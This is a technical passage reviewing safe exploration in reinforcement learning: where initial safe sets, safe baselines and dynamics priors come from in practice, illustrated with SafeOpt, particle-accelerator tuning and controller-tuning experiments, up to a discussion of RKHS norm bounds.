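# Where initial safe sets, safe baselines and dynamics priors come from in real deployments

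## What must a learner know before it can explore without a violation?

Safe exploration is the part of reinforcement learning concerned with harm done while learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control something by trial and error. It acts, observes what happens, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Errors are harmless in a video game, but on a machine that can break or hurt people, some are too serious to make even once. A program that has never acted on the machine cannot tell from experience which errors those are.

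Researchers have built methods meant to stay within a safety limit throughout learning. All of them require a designer to supply prior knowledge before the first action, such as a setting that already works, a controller that somebody trusts, or a model of the machine with a bound on its error. The proofs show that learning stays safe if this knowledge is correct. Researchers have paid much less attention to where the knowledge comes from. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) remarked that earlier methods relied on known backup policies without making clear how to find them. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) made much the same complaint about methods that begin from a safe initial policy in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*.

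### The constrained problem

A controlled system is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has states $s$ and actions $a$. A state includes everything about the system that affects what happens next. A transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state. Each step yields a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

Safety enters as a separate signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, which is zero when nothing is wrong and positive when something is. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, give the example of a robot that incurs a cost of 1 each time it hits an obstacle. Keeping cost apart from reward stops a policy from paying for collisions with good performance elsewhere. The learner then looks for

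$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

In words: find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$, the safety budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. (Some authors use a fixed number of steps and no discount.)

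The learner doesn't know the transition rule and finds out about it by acting. If the rule were known, this would be a planning problem that a computer could solve without running the machine.

### Three different promises

Authors use the word "safe" for guarantees of very different strength, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

The strictest guarantee is that no step violates the limit, meaning $h(s_t) \le 0$ for all $t$, where $h$ is positive in unsafe states. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) frames the problem this way and requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. It also notes that a learner can't meet this requirement by halting just before an unsafe state. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed hasn't violated the limit yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. The policy has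 to be safe over an infinite horizon, so a state counts as safe only if the learner can stay safe from there onward.

The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a probabilistic version of the same guarantee, in which each constraint holds at each step with probability at least $p$. Even if $p$ is 99%, a run of a hundred steps contains at least one violation about 63% of the time when failures are independent.

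The budget promise concerns expected total cost, for every policy that the learner uses. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, require that

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,J_c(\pi_n) \le d \ \text{ for all } n = 1,\dots,N\,\big] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $\pi_n$ is the policy in episode $n$ and $\delta$ is a small allowed chance of failure. The probability here is the chance that the learner never picks an over-budget policy. The cost inside the brackets is still an average. Take a cost of 1 per collision, no discounting, and $d = 0.01$. A thousand episodes can then include ten collisions on average with the promise fully kept. Huang and colleagues describe their result as zero constraint violation, which is right under their definition and easy to misread. Yang and colleagues, who use the same kind of constraint, say outright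 that it tolerates a few unsafe actions within an episode.

If each violating step counts as 1 toward the budget $d$, with no discounting, the chance of any violation in an episode is at most $d$, because the expected number of violations can't be smaller than the probability of at least one. Setting $d = 0$ therefore gives the step-by-step promise, while any larger budget allows some chance of a violation.

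Other methods promise a safe policy only at the end of training. SAC-Lagrangian, a typical example, penalizes unsafe behavior and adjusts the weight of the penalty as training goes on. Yang and colleagues note that it may well be unsafe during training. Many other deep reinforcement learning algorithms belong to this group, according to As and colleagues. Such methods are fine for training in a simulator. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) shows that a learner can reach a good final policy without meeting the stricter requirement of no violations during training. In one experiment, the learner began with a cautious estimate of which actions were safe and trained for twenty episodes. Its final policy was safe from nearly every state where safety was possible, but it entered the failure set four times during training, the last time in episode 15.

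From here on, "zero-violation method" means a method whose step-by-step or budget promise holds throughout learning. This excludes methods that are safe only at the end.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Suppose the water level $x$ in a tank, measured from a target, must stay between $-1$ and $1$. Above that range the tank overflows, and below it the pump runs dry. The level is now exactly $1$. The valve has only two positions, $u = -0.5$ and $u = +0.5$, and the controller must pick one at every step. In world A the valve works as labeled, so $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. In world B it is wired backwards, so $x_{t+1} = x_t - u_t$.

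The two worlds look identical before the first action, so the learner chooses that action with the same probabilities in both. Suppose it picks $u = -0.5$ with probability $q$.

- In world A that choice brings the level down to $0.5$, and the other choice raises it to $1.5$. The chance of an overflow is $1-q$.
- In world B the outcomes swap, and the chance of an overflow is $q$.

The larger of $q$ and $1-q$ is at least one half, so no learner can guarantee an overflow probability below 50% in both worlds, and a learner that doesn't randomise is certain to overflow in one of them. More computation doesn't help, because the learner has no information that differs between the worlds. More actions can raise this bound. With $k$ valve positions and $k$ possible worlds, each with a different single harmless position, no learner can guarantee a violation probability below $1 - 1/k$ in every world.

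The budget promise fails for the same reason. If an overflow counts as 1 against the budget, the first step uses at least one half in expectation in one of the worlds, which breaks any smaller budget. The end-of-training promise can still be kept, because the learner can overflow once, learn the wiring and behave perfectly from then on. Methods of this kind can therefore start with no prior knowledge, at least where the system recovers from the overflow.

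*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a starker version called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell beforehand which is which. Most authors just state the conclusion. Huang et al. say that an agent that starts with no information cannot achieve zero violation, and As et al. call the problem ill-posed without assumptions.

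There are some natural objections to the tank.

A learner controlling the level in a tank could stay safe by leaving the valve in a neutral position, if that position were known to hold the level. But somebody has to supply that fact about the tank, and many systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no such position. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that works in every state.

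A better objection is that the learner should start in the middle of the tank, at $x = 0$, and nudge the valve a little. This would reveal the wiring without spilling anything. Many real methods proceed roughly this way, and the approach can work well.

The nudge is safe only if small movements have small effects and the middle of the tank has room on both sides. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in any system whose dynamics can jump, a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour. An assumed limit on how abruptly the system responds (a regularity assumption) is itself prior knowledge.

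A learner can also ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues divide the ways around their problem into assuming that every error is recoverable, supplying prior knowledge, and allowing outside help. Their algorithm takes the last approach. It starts with no knowledge of the environment and queries a mentor in unfamiliar states, and the rate of queries falls towards zero over time. The learner still relies on prior knowledge, but gets it from the mentor as needed. The algorithm also assumes that what the mentor does in one state is informative about similar states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in general an algorithm either queries the mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result only when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.

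### Three forms of prior knowledge

What the tank's controller needs is some fact that is false in world B. Such facts come in three main forms.

An **initial safe set** is a collection of states or settings that the designer considers safe before learning starts. For the tank, it could contain a single entry, which says that position $-0.5$ is safe at level 1. That is false in world B, so the entry rules out world B and gives the learner a first move. After that move the level is $0.5$, which the entry doesn't cover. The learner has seen which way the valve works, but it can use that observation only if it may assume that the valve works the same way at $0.5$. SafeOpt, a method for tuning a machine's settings, starts from a set like this and enlarges it with that kind of assumption.

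A **safe baseline** is a whole policy that satisfies the constraint. The rule "choose $-0.5$ when the level is above target and $+0.5$ otherwise" keeps the tank within its limits in world A but overflows it at once in world B. Anyone who can vouch for this rule has therefore excluded world B, perhaps without thinking about the wiring. The learner can follow the baseline at the start and fall back on it whenever its own choice looks doubtful. But the learner still doesn't know why the baseline works or how far it can safely depart from it.

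A **dynamics prior** is a model of how the system responds, together with a bound on the model's error. Brunke and colleagues split the true dynamics into a known part and an unknown part to be learned from data. Suppose an engineer supplies the model $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + e_t$ and vouches that the error $e_t$ is at most $0.2$ in either direction. In world B, position $-0.5$ takes the level from $1$ to $1.5$, where the model predicts $0.5$. The error would be $1.0$, so the prior rules out world B. If the engineer could vouch only for a bound of $1.0$, world B would remain possible and the model would not help the learner choose a first action, even if the model were perfect.

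The bound does as much work here as the model. Wendl and colleagues write the prior as a set of possible dynamics,

$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{\, f : |f - \mu_0| \le u \,\},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the model's prediction and $u$ (here an error bound, not a valve position) may vary from state to state. If the set contains the true dynamics with a stated probability, it is a calibrated model set.

### Turning one form into another

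These forms are partly interchangeable, which matters in practice because a site may have a good model and no trusted controller, or the reverse.

Go back to the tank, with a valve that can now take any value. Keep the engineer's model, with its error of at most $0.2$, and add the controller $u = -0.5x$, which corrects half of the deviation at each step. Then

$$|x_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|x_t| + 0.2 .$$

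If the level starts anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, the next level is at most $0.7$ from the target, and the same bound holds at every later step. The band from $-1$ to $1$ is therefore an invariant set, meaning that a level that starts inside it stays inside it under this controller. This safe set comes from a model and a controller, with no experiments on the tank.

The result depends on the error bound $\varepsilon$. A band of half-width $c$ is invariant when $0.5c + \varepsilon \le c$, or $c \ge 2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $0.5$, the band must be wider than the tank allows, so this argument cannot establish a safe set for this controller.

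The invariant set also lets the learner experiment. Any valve setting with $|x+u| \le 0.8$ leaves the level inside the band whatever the error is, and the controller can take over from there. At level 1, the learner can try any setting from $-1.8$ to $-0.2$, whereas the initial safe set permitted only one.

Berkenkamp and colleagues do this for systems where nobody can work out the answer by hand. They use a Lyapunov function $v$, which acts as a measure of distance from rest; for a mechanical system its energy is a good candidate. If the controller moves every state with $v \le c$ to a state with a lower $v$, the system can't leave that region. Since the model is uncertain, they test the highest plausible next value, $u_n(x,\pi(x))$, and they test it at grid points a distance $\tau$ apart:

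$$u_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau .$$

The last term is a margin for the gaps between grid points, and the constant $L_{\Delta v}$ comes from the regularity assumption. If the test passes at every grid point inside the region, the whole region is invariant with probability at least $1-\delta$. The starting controller can come from the same physics model, since most models are accurate near the operating point and less accurate farther away. The demonstration used a simulated pendulum, so it tests the mathematics more than whether the priors are available in real deployments.

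*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) defines the safe set as the largest set of states within the constraints where some controller, not fixed in advance, can keep the system despite any disturbance within an assumed bound. A tighter bound gives a larger safe set and lets the learner explore more freely, which tempts designers to be optimistic about their models. But if the real disturbances exceed the bound, the guarantee no longer holds.

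Conversions also work in the other direction. A designer with a calibrated model set can search for a policy that meets the budget under every model in the set and use it as a safe baseline. If the initial safe set consists of policies, a safe baseline is already a small initial safe set. This is the case for As and colleagues, who require only a nonempty set $\mathcal{S}_0$ in which every policy has $J_c(\pi) \le d$.

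### How the requirement appears in recent work

Papers usually state this prior knowledge in a line or two among their numbered assumptions. Wendl and colleagues, whose method SOOPER uses the baseline as a fallback, begin their Assumption 4 with "We assume access to a pessimistic policy prior". That policy must satisfy the constraint for all dynamics in $\mathcal{F}_0$. Other assumptions add known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, so the method needs more prior knowledge than the policy alone.

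*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that tests replacement policies before deployment. Its Assumption 4.4, "Safe start", includes the condition "The initial policy is safe", which can hold by construction or through a statistical check on the policy's own runs in the real system. This is a weaker requirement than that of Wendl and colleagues, because it concerns only one policy and needs no accurate simulator. But the statistical check requires running the policy before anyone knows whether it is safe. The operator has already taken that risk with a controller that has been in service for years. Checking a new policy this way exposes the system to the possible violations that the constraint was supposed to prevent.

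Huang and colleagues require a baseline whose expected cost is below the limit $d$ by at least a known margin $\kappa > 0$, so that $J_c(\pi_0) \le d - \kappa$. This margin leaves room for the cost that exploration can add. If costs are scaled so that no episode can exceed 1, acting at random with probability $\epsilon_0$ at one step of an episode adds at most $\epsilon_0$ to the expected cost. A baseline whose expected cost is already $d$ has no room for this increase.

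People supplied learners with outside knowledge long before these theorems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) traces the idea of a program that learns from external advice to John McCarthy in 1959. It divides later work into initial knowledge given to the learner, policies derived from a teacher's demonstrations, and advice from a teacher during learning. For instance, the winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition evolved neural networks from a starting population that included copies of error-free teacher policies. Crashes became rarer mostly as a by-product of faster learning.

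García and Fernández already saw that giving a learner prior knowledge only at the start wasn't enough. Once the learner explores beyond what it was shown, it reaches states it has no information about, and the risk of damage rises again. Zero-violation methods therefore keep the prior in force throughout learning, as a fallback or as an error bound that limits every choice. This requires the prior to be true, whereas prior knowledge used only to start learning just has to be useful.

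Huang and colleagues suggest that a designer could get one from solutions already in service, such as rule-based driving systems and expert-guided cellular networks, or by imitating experts. As and colleagues mention simulators and offline demonstrations. Yang and colleagues train a "safe guide" in a controlled environment where violations do no harm, then transfer it to the target environment, assuming that the safety-related dynamics are the same in both. The table lists the main sources and what somebody has to vouch for in each case.

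| Practical source | Form of prior it yields | What somebody must vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| A plant already running | Initial safe set (its present settings) | The limit holds at those settings and conditions haven't changed |
| A hand-built or rule-based controller | Safe baseline | It meets the constraint from every state where it may have to take over |
| Expert demonstrations | Safe baseline by imitation, or an initial safe set | The copy behaves like the expert, including away from the demonstrated path |
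| Logged data | Dynamics prior, or a cautious policy trained on the log | The log covers the conditions that the learner will meet |
| A physics model | Dynamics prior; with a controller, an invariant set | The error bound |
| A simulator | Dynamics prior, or a safe baseline trained inside it | The size of the gap between simulator and reality |

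## How does a setting that already works become an initial safe set?

The operators of a running machine already believe that its current setting is safe, because the alarms are quiet and the readings are steady. A learner can start with that one setting as its safe set, but it has to try others to improve on it. Methods that start this way therefore add a regularity assumption, and much of the practical work goes into choosing it.

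These methods apply the limit to every setting the learner tries, not to an expected total over many trials. A trial may last seconds or minutes, and a single number, such as the peak temperature or the average beam loss, summarizes it.

### How SafeOpt grows a safe set

Most of this work builds on SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their motivating cases was therapy for spinal cord injuries, where a doctor can choose among many patterns of electrical stimulation, some of which hurt. The doctor would start with patterns similar to those known to be safe, then try less similar ones.

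SafeOpt treats the machine as a function that turns a setting $x$ into readings. It assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next, which makes the problem much simpler than full reinforcement learning. In the original version, the learner maximizes a single quantity that must also stay above a threshold. Machines more often have a performance score and separate readings with upper limits. For one such reading, $g(x)$, which must not exceed 0, the procedure runs as follows.

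1. The designer supplies the initial safe set $S_0$, which Sui and colleagues call the seed set. It can contain a single setting.
2. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the readings so far. This statistical model gives each setting a predicted reading $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near earlier trials and larger far from them. The confidence bounds are $u(x) = \mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$ and $l(x) = \mu(x) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious they are.
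3. It certifies every setting $x'$ that lies close enough to a known safe setting $x$, meaning that $u(x) + L\,d(x,x') \le 0$. Here $d$ is the distance between the two settings and $L$ is the most that the reading can change per unit of distance. $L$ is the regularity assumption.
4. Among the certified settings it looks for those that might perform best, and for those where a favourable reading would certify new settings. It picks whichever of these has the widest bounds.
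5. It runs the machine at that setting, records the readings and returns to step 2.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner never tries a setting that violates the limit, and that it ends up close to the best setting it can safely reach. The proof assumes a correct $L$, a bound on how irregular the function is, limited measurement noise, and a seed set in which every setting is safe. The guarantee applies to the underlying value $g(x)$, so a noisy reading at a safe setting can still be above the limit.

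SafeOpt assumes that the seeds are safe. Before the first trial it sets each seed's upper bound at the limit, and later readings can only lower that bound. If the operators are wrong about a seed, the bounds will never show it. The assumption is mild on a running machine, since anyone can check the instruments.

The choice of seed has a bigger effect on what the learner can find. Suppose good settings lie on both sides of a band of unsafe ones. A learner that starts on the left expands its safe set up to the band and stops, even if the best setting is on the right. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting reachable from the seeds, which may be far worse than the best one overall. A second seed on the right would solve the problem, but an operator would have to know one already.

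A test of SafeOpt on film ratings shows how the safe set grows from a seed, in a setting where errors do no harm. The seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. A comparable algorithm without the safety rule explored more widely, and its fourth film, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was rated below the threshold.

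### One reading, one limit

An engineer rescales a temperature reading as

$$g = \frac{\text{reading} - \text{limit}}{\text{limit}},$$

so that $g = 0$ at the limit. At the present setting, $x = 0$, the machine runs at half its limit and $g = -0.5$. The engineer assumes that $g$ changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. Any setting with $-0.5 + 2|x| \le 0$ is then safe, which means every setting within 0.25 of the present one. The single working setting has become an interval.

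The learner tries $x = 0.25$ and reads $-0.3$. The worst case there was 0, so the machine is less sensitive than the worst case assumed. The same rule, applied from this new point, certifies settings up to $0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40$. If the reading at 0.40 is $-0.2$, the edge moves to 0.50. The steps shrink as the reading approaches the limit. Measurement error also shrinks them. If the reading at the initial setting could be off by 0.1, its upper bound is $-0.4$ and the first interval reaches only to 0.20.

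Now suppose the true rate is 4. The reading at the edge of the first interval can then be $-0.5 + 4 \times 0.25 = +0.5$, which is 50% above the limit, and every setting beyond 0.125 in the harmful direction violates it. The learner is quite likely to try those settings, because the bounds are usually widest at the edge of the certified set, and SafeOpt tends to sample where the bounds are wide.

Limiting the size of each step helps. If the learner may move by at most 0.1 at a time, the worst first reading is $-0.1$, still within the limit. The two readings would also differ by 0.4 over a distance of 0.1, which shows, before any violation, that the assumed rate is wrong. But SafeOpt takes $L$ as given, so somebody has to notice the discrepancy, and an engineer may have had no good way of knowing $L$ beforehand.

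A seed also needs slack, because when a machine runs exactly at its limit, $g = 0$ and no setting beyond its present one can be certified as safe. A plant already pushed to its limit for profit is therefore a poor place to start. The margin that Huang and colleagues require below the budget provides such slack.

Real machines have many limits at once. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to handle multiple constraints. It gives each constraint its own confidence bounds and certifies a setting as safe only if those bounds show that it satisfies every constraint. The seed settings must also satisfy every constraint, and the constraint with the least room in a given direction limits how far the safe set can grow that way.

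Engineers seldom know the value of $L$. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) drops $L$ because it is one more parameter to tune, and certifies settings as safe directly from the bounds of the Gaussian process. The method needs no model of the machine, only the structure of the controller and some initial safe values for its parameters. It still assumes regularity through the kernel, the part of the Gaussian process that specifies how strongly readings at two settings resemble each other. The kernel's main parameter is the lengthscale, roughly the distance over which readings stay similar, and setting it too long has the same effect as setting $L$ too small.

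### Tuning a particle accelerator

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, give a full account of how people assemble this knowledge on a large machine. They tuned two accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. One, the High Intensity Proton Accelerator, produces a proton beam of about 1.3 megawatts. Protons lost from the beam heat the machine and make it radioactive, so operators regularly readjust the magnets to reduce these losses. Simulations are typically not accurate enough to find the right magnet settings offline. If a loss signal crosses its limit, an interlock (an automatic protection system) stops the beam, and restarting takes time.

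The learner adjusted up to 16 quadrupoles (magnets that focus the beam) in the line leading to the first cyclotron. It tried to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals while keeping 224 signals within their limits. These 224 were mostly collimator currents and temperatures and loss-monitor readings. Searching 16 dimensions at once is demanding, so the method, called LineBO, alternates between sampling a small region around the best setting so far and searching along a single line in a promising direction. In both phases it tries only settings that its model predicts to be safe.

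The present setting of the magnets was only one part of the prior knowledge:

- The limits came from the existing protection system. Where a signal had a warning level, Kirschner and colleagues used that level and not the higher one at which the interlock trips, so a small violation need not stop the beam.
- The allowed range was ±2 amperes for each magnet, which is typical of what operators use for tuning. The team chose the ranges with system experts so that a change of less than 10% of the range would not suddenly push a signal to a critical value.
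- The lengthscale was 0.2 of the range. The team plotted the settings that the model predicted to be safe, so that experts could look at the plot and ask for a shorter lengthscale if it seemed too bold.
- The usual configuration kept a margin of 10% below each limit and moved by at most 10% of the range in one step. Small steps also gave the machine's feedback systems time to follow.
- The model treated every setting as unsafe until data suggested otherwise.

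So the operators supplied much of the regularity assumption as well as the seed. Their knowledge of how far one can change a magnet's setting before something happens informed the choice of ranges, and the lengthscale is meaningful only relative to those ranges.

The confidence bounds were narrower than a "guarantee" implies. Kirschner and colleagues set $\beta = 1$, which puts the upper bound one standard deviation above the prediction. If the model is right, the true value at a given setting still exceeds this bound about 16% of the time. The theory derives $\beta$ from quantities such as the irregularity of the true function, which nobody had measured here, and the team treated $\beta$ as a tuning parameter. Much of the protection in practice came from the margin, the small steps and the warning levels.

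The first trials used a beam current of 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of the production current, because losses are lower there and leave more room under the limits. The team deliberately worsened a working setting by moving five magnets away from their normal values by hand, so that the algorithms had something to improve, and recorded the result as a common starting point.

At this low current, two methods that ignored the limits tripped the interlock, Nelder–Mead (a standard search method) at step 12 and LineBO without its safety rule at step 19. Another unconstrained method, CMA-ES, crossed a limit at step 12 without stopping the beam. The safe variants all completed their runs. CMA-ES reached about the same final loss as they did, so the safety rule had little effect on performance here.

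The second experiment ran at full current, about 1,930 microamperes, with all 16 magnets and no deliberate detuning. CMA-ES tripped the interlock and stopped after 50 steps. A safe variant that searched along one magnet at a time also tripped it and stopped after 110 steps. The variant that chose its own search directions completed two runs without interruption.

This experiment used an earlier configuration, with no safety margin and a single constraint equal to the largest of the 224 rescaled signals. Merging the signals saves computing time. Kirschner and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the interlock. The merged constraint may not have been smooth, which would have made the confidence bounds invalid, or noise may have pushed a signal over its limit when it was already very close.

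Merging two signals into their maximum can mislead a learner. Suppose the signals are $g_1 = -0.3 - x$ and $g_2 = -0.9 + 3x$, each with a limit of 0. As $x$ increases from 0 to 0.15, the maximum falls from $-0.3$ to $-0.45$, so conditions appear to be improving to a learner that observes only the maximum. Beyond 0.15, $g_2$ is the larger signal, and the maximum rises three times as fast as it fell, reaching the limit at $x = 0.3$. A learner with a separate model for each signal could have detected the rise in $g_2$ from the start.

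But merging doesn't always cause problems. On SwissFEL, the institute's X-ray laser, the team combined 16 loss monitors into one constraint and observed no losses during optimization. The successful full-current runs on the proton machine also used the merged constraint. There were too few runs to tell how much of the failure was due to the merging, the missing margin or bad luck.

The learner also loses data when an interlock trips, because the protection system stops the beam before the size of the violation is registered. Less extreme unexpected measurements can leave the model with no setting it classifies as safe. In that case, Kirschner and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier safe point, such as the original operating point, and restarting with a shorter lengthscale.

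### Where other machines got their seeds

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* starts from a much weaker setting than an accelerator in daily operation provides. A small commercial drone had a position controller with two gains, which set how strongly it reacted to errors. The seed was one pair of gains, $(-0.4, -0.4)$, with which the drone flew stably but badly. Lowering the gains further made the drone unstable, so the seed was near the edge of the safe region.

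The experimenters defined safety as a minimum performance score, reasoning that an unstable controller would score far worse. They had to set the threshold below the seed's score because, as the slack calculation shows, a seed at the threshold cannot certify its neighbours. The learner sampled close to the seed first, then farther away. With bounds two standard deviations wide, it tried no gains that scored below the threshold in 30 experiments. An ordinary optimizer would have begun with $(0.1, 0.1)$, which makes the drone unstable.

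An initial safe setting can also come from a supplier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tuned six controller gains for an electric motor, starting from the controller that came with the manufacturer's model of the system. That controller met all three of their thresholds, on performance, steady-state error and control-signal energy. Their method found much better gains but violated thresholds 39 times over five runs of 100 trials each. A standard SafeOpt variant also had 39 violations, and a third method had 61.

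Wang and colleagues stress that most of these were violations of the performance threshold, meaning the motor responded more slowly or less accurately than desired, and that they saw no violation of the energy limit that protects the hardware. That distinction matters less for the theory than for the motor, because the algorithm used the same kind of confidence bound for all three thresholds, and some of those bounds failed. The same method had no violations on artificial test functions in a hundred runs per function. The seed was safe in both settings, so the violations on the motor probably came from the assumptions used to grow the set. Wang and colleagues advise adding physical interlocks and emergency shutdown to safety-critical machines.

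A setting that already works gives one point inside the safe region. Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, also located the region's edge before optimizing. They worked on one axis of an industrial grinding machine, whose controller has an outer position loop and an inner velocity loop. Starting from the nominal gains, they raised one gain at a time until the vibration in the position error passed 0.4 millimetres. They called the gains at that point critical, limited the search to 75% of those values, and added a penalty for approaching them.

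Finding the point where the machine starts to vibrate took 26 experiments, compared with 15 to gather initial data and 5 for the optimization itself. The overshoot fell by half. The procedure replaces part of the smoothness assumption with a measurement, but it requires deliberately driving the machine to that point. A grinding axis can tolerate this in a tuning mode with no workpiece, whereas a quadrotor might crash. The scan also ignores how the two gains affect each other, so a pair below both caps could in principle still be unstable.

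Khosravi and colleagues had tried SafeOpt in simulation first. They started it from 15 settings in a range that a model of the axis had shown to be safe, and ran it for 50 iterations. With the kernel parameters fitted to the initial data, the median run had 5 violations. With shorter lengthscales and more assumed uncertainty, it had none but converged more slowly. Their own method had 1. They attribute the difference to SafeOpt exploring the boundary even when the best setting lies well inside it. Although all the runs began from safe settings, fitting the lengthscale to 15 safe readings evidently didn't yield safe bounds.

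Industrial equipment often comes with an auto-tuner, whose result could also serve as a seed. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) used an auto-tuner as a benchmark on a precision motion stage and improved on it with a faster form of SafeOpt. Khosravi and colleagues list heat pumps among the systems that researchers have tuned with SafeOpt.

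Finding an initial safe set is harder in medicine, because a new patient has no operating history. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on spinal stimulation using muscle responses recorded from injured rats during 351 stimulations, which covered 126 electrode configurations. The algorithm safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations, while the version without a safety rule soon chose bad ones. But the experimenters had fitted the kernel to data from those same stimulations. A clinician treating somebody for the first time would have to get a tolerable first stimulus and the kernel's lengthscale from elsewhere, presumably other patients.

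### When the conditions change

Operators vouch for a setting under the conditions in which they have run it. In the grinding study, the best gains found without the extra penalty were at the edge of the safe range. Khosravi and colleagues considered this acceptable during tuning, but the additional loads in actual grinding could make the same gains unsafe. Wear has a similar effect, and they warn that significant physical changes can make the critical gains inaccurate.

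*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* handles changes of this kind by adding the external conditions, which it calls the context, as extra inputs to the Gaussian process. Readings taken in one context then help predict results in similar ones, and the learner may be able to certify settings for conditions in which it has no readings. This works only if the machine can measure the context and the kernel accurately represents how similar two contexts are.

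The safety theorem for this version assumes at least one known safe setting in every context that occurs. Operators can meet this assumption by supplying a seed for each context in advance. Otherwise the algorithm has to stop when its safe set is empty and wait for an expert to supply a new seed.

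## Can the assumptions that let a safe set grow be checked in practice?

Operators can check a seed by reading their instruments. It is harder to check how far safety extends beyond the seed, because nobody has tried those settings. SafeOpt and related algorithms use a Gaussian process to infer which untried settings are safe, and their proofs require a bound on how irregular the unknown function may be. The safety limit applies to every setting the learner tries.

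### What the confidence band assumes

A common choice for the kernel, the similarity rule inside a Gaussian process, is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\big(-(x-x')^2 / 2\ell^2\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the lengthscale.

Every kernel has a family of functions that belongs to it, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The family contains all weighted sums of copies of the kernel placed at different settings, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, and the limits of such sums. The norm of such a function is

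$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i,x_j)} ,$$

and it measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel.

Suppose a reading is $+1$ at one setting and $-1$ at another. Any function through both points has a norm of at least $\sqrt{2/(1-k)}$, where $k$ is the kernel's value for that pair. This minimum is 2.3 if the settings are one lengthscale apart, 4.1 at half a lengthscale and 8.1 at a quarter. Two readings of $+1$ half a lengthscale apart require a norm of only 1.0. The minimum also depends on the engineer's choice of lengthscale $\ell$. If the opposite readings are half a lengthscale apart, doubling $\ell$ puts them a quarter of a lengthscale apart and raises the minimum from 4.1 to 8.1, so a norm bound of 5 that was possible before is now false.

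These figures are minimums. Another function could pass through the same two points with a tall spike between them and have a norm of 100. Readings can therefore show that a norm bound is too small, but not that it is large enough. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) states more generally that finite data usually yield only an underestimate of the norm.

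The bound matters because it sets the width of the confidence band. If the true function $g$ has norm at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every setting and after every trial,

$$|g(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(x), \qquad \sqrt{\beta_t} = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K_t/\lambda\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the measurement noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between the settings tried so far. The norm bound $B$ adds directly to the number of standard deviations, so a bound of 10 requires a band more than ten standard deviations wide on each side.

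That is far wider than the one or two standard deviations used in the accelerator and drone experiments. Two standard deviations is reasonable at a single setting if the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, but a machine has one fixed response, and a safety guarantee has to cover all settings and trials at once.

### The case against norm bounds

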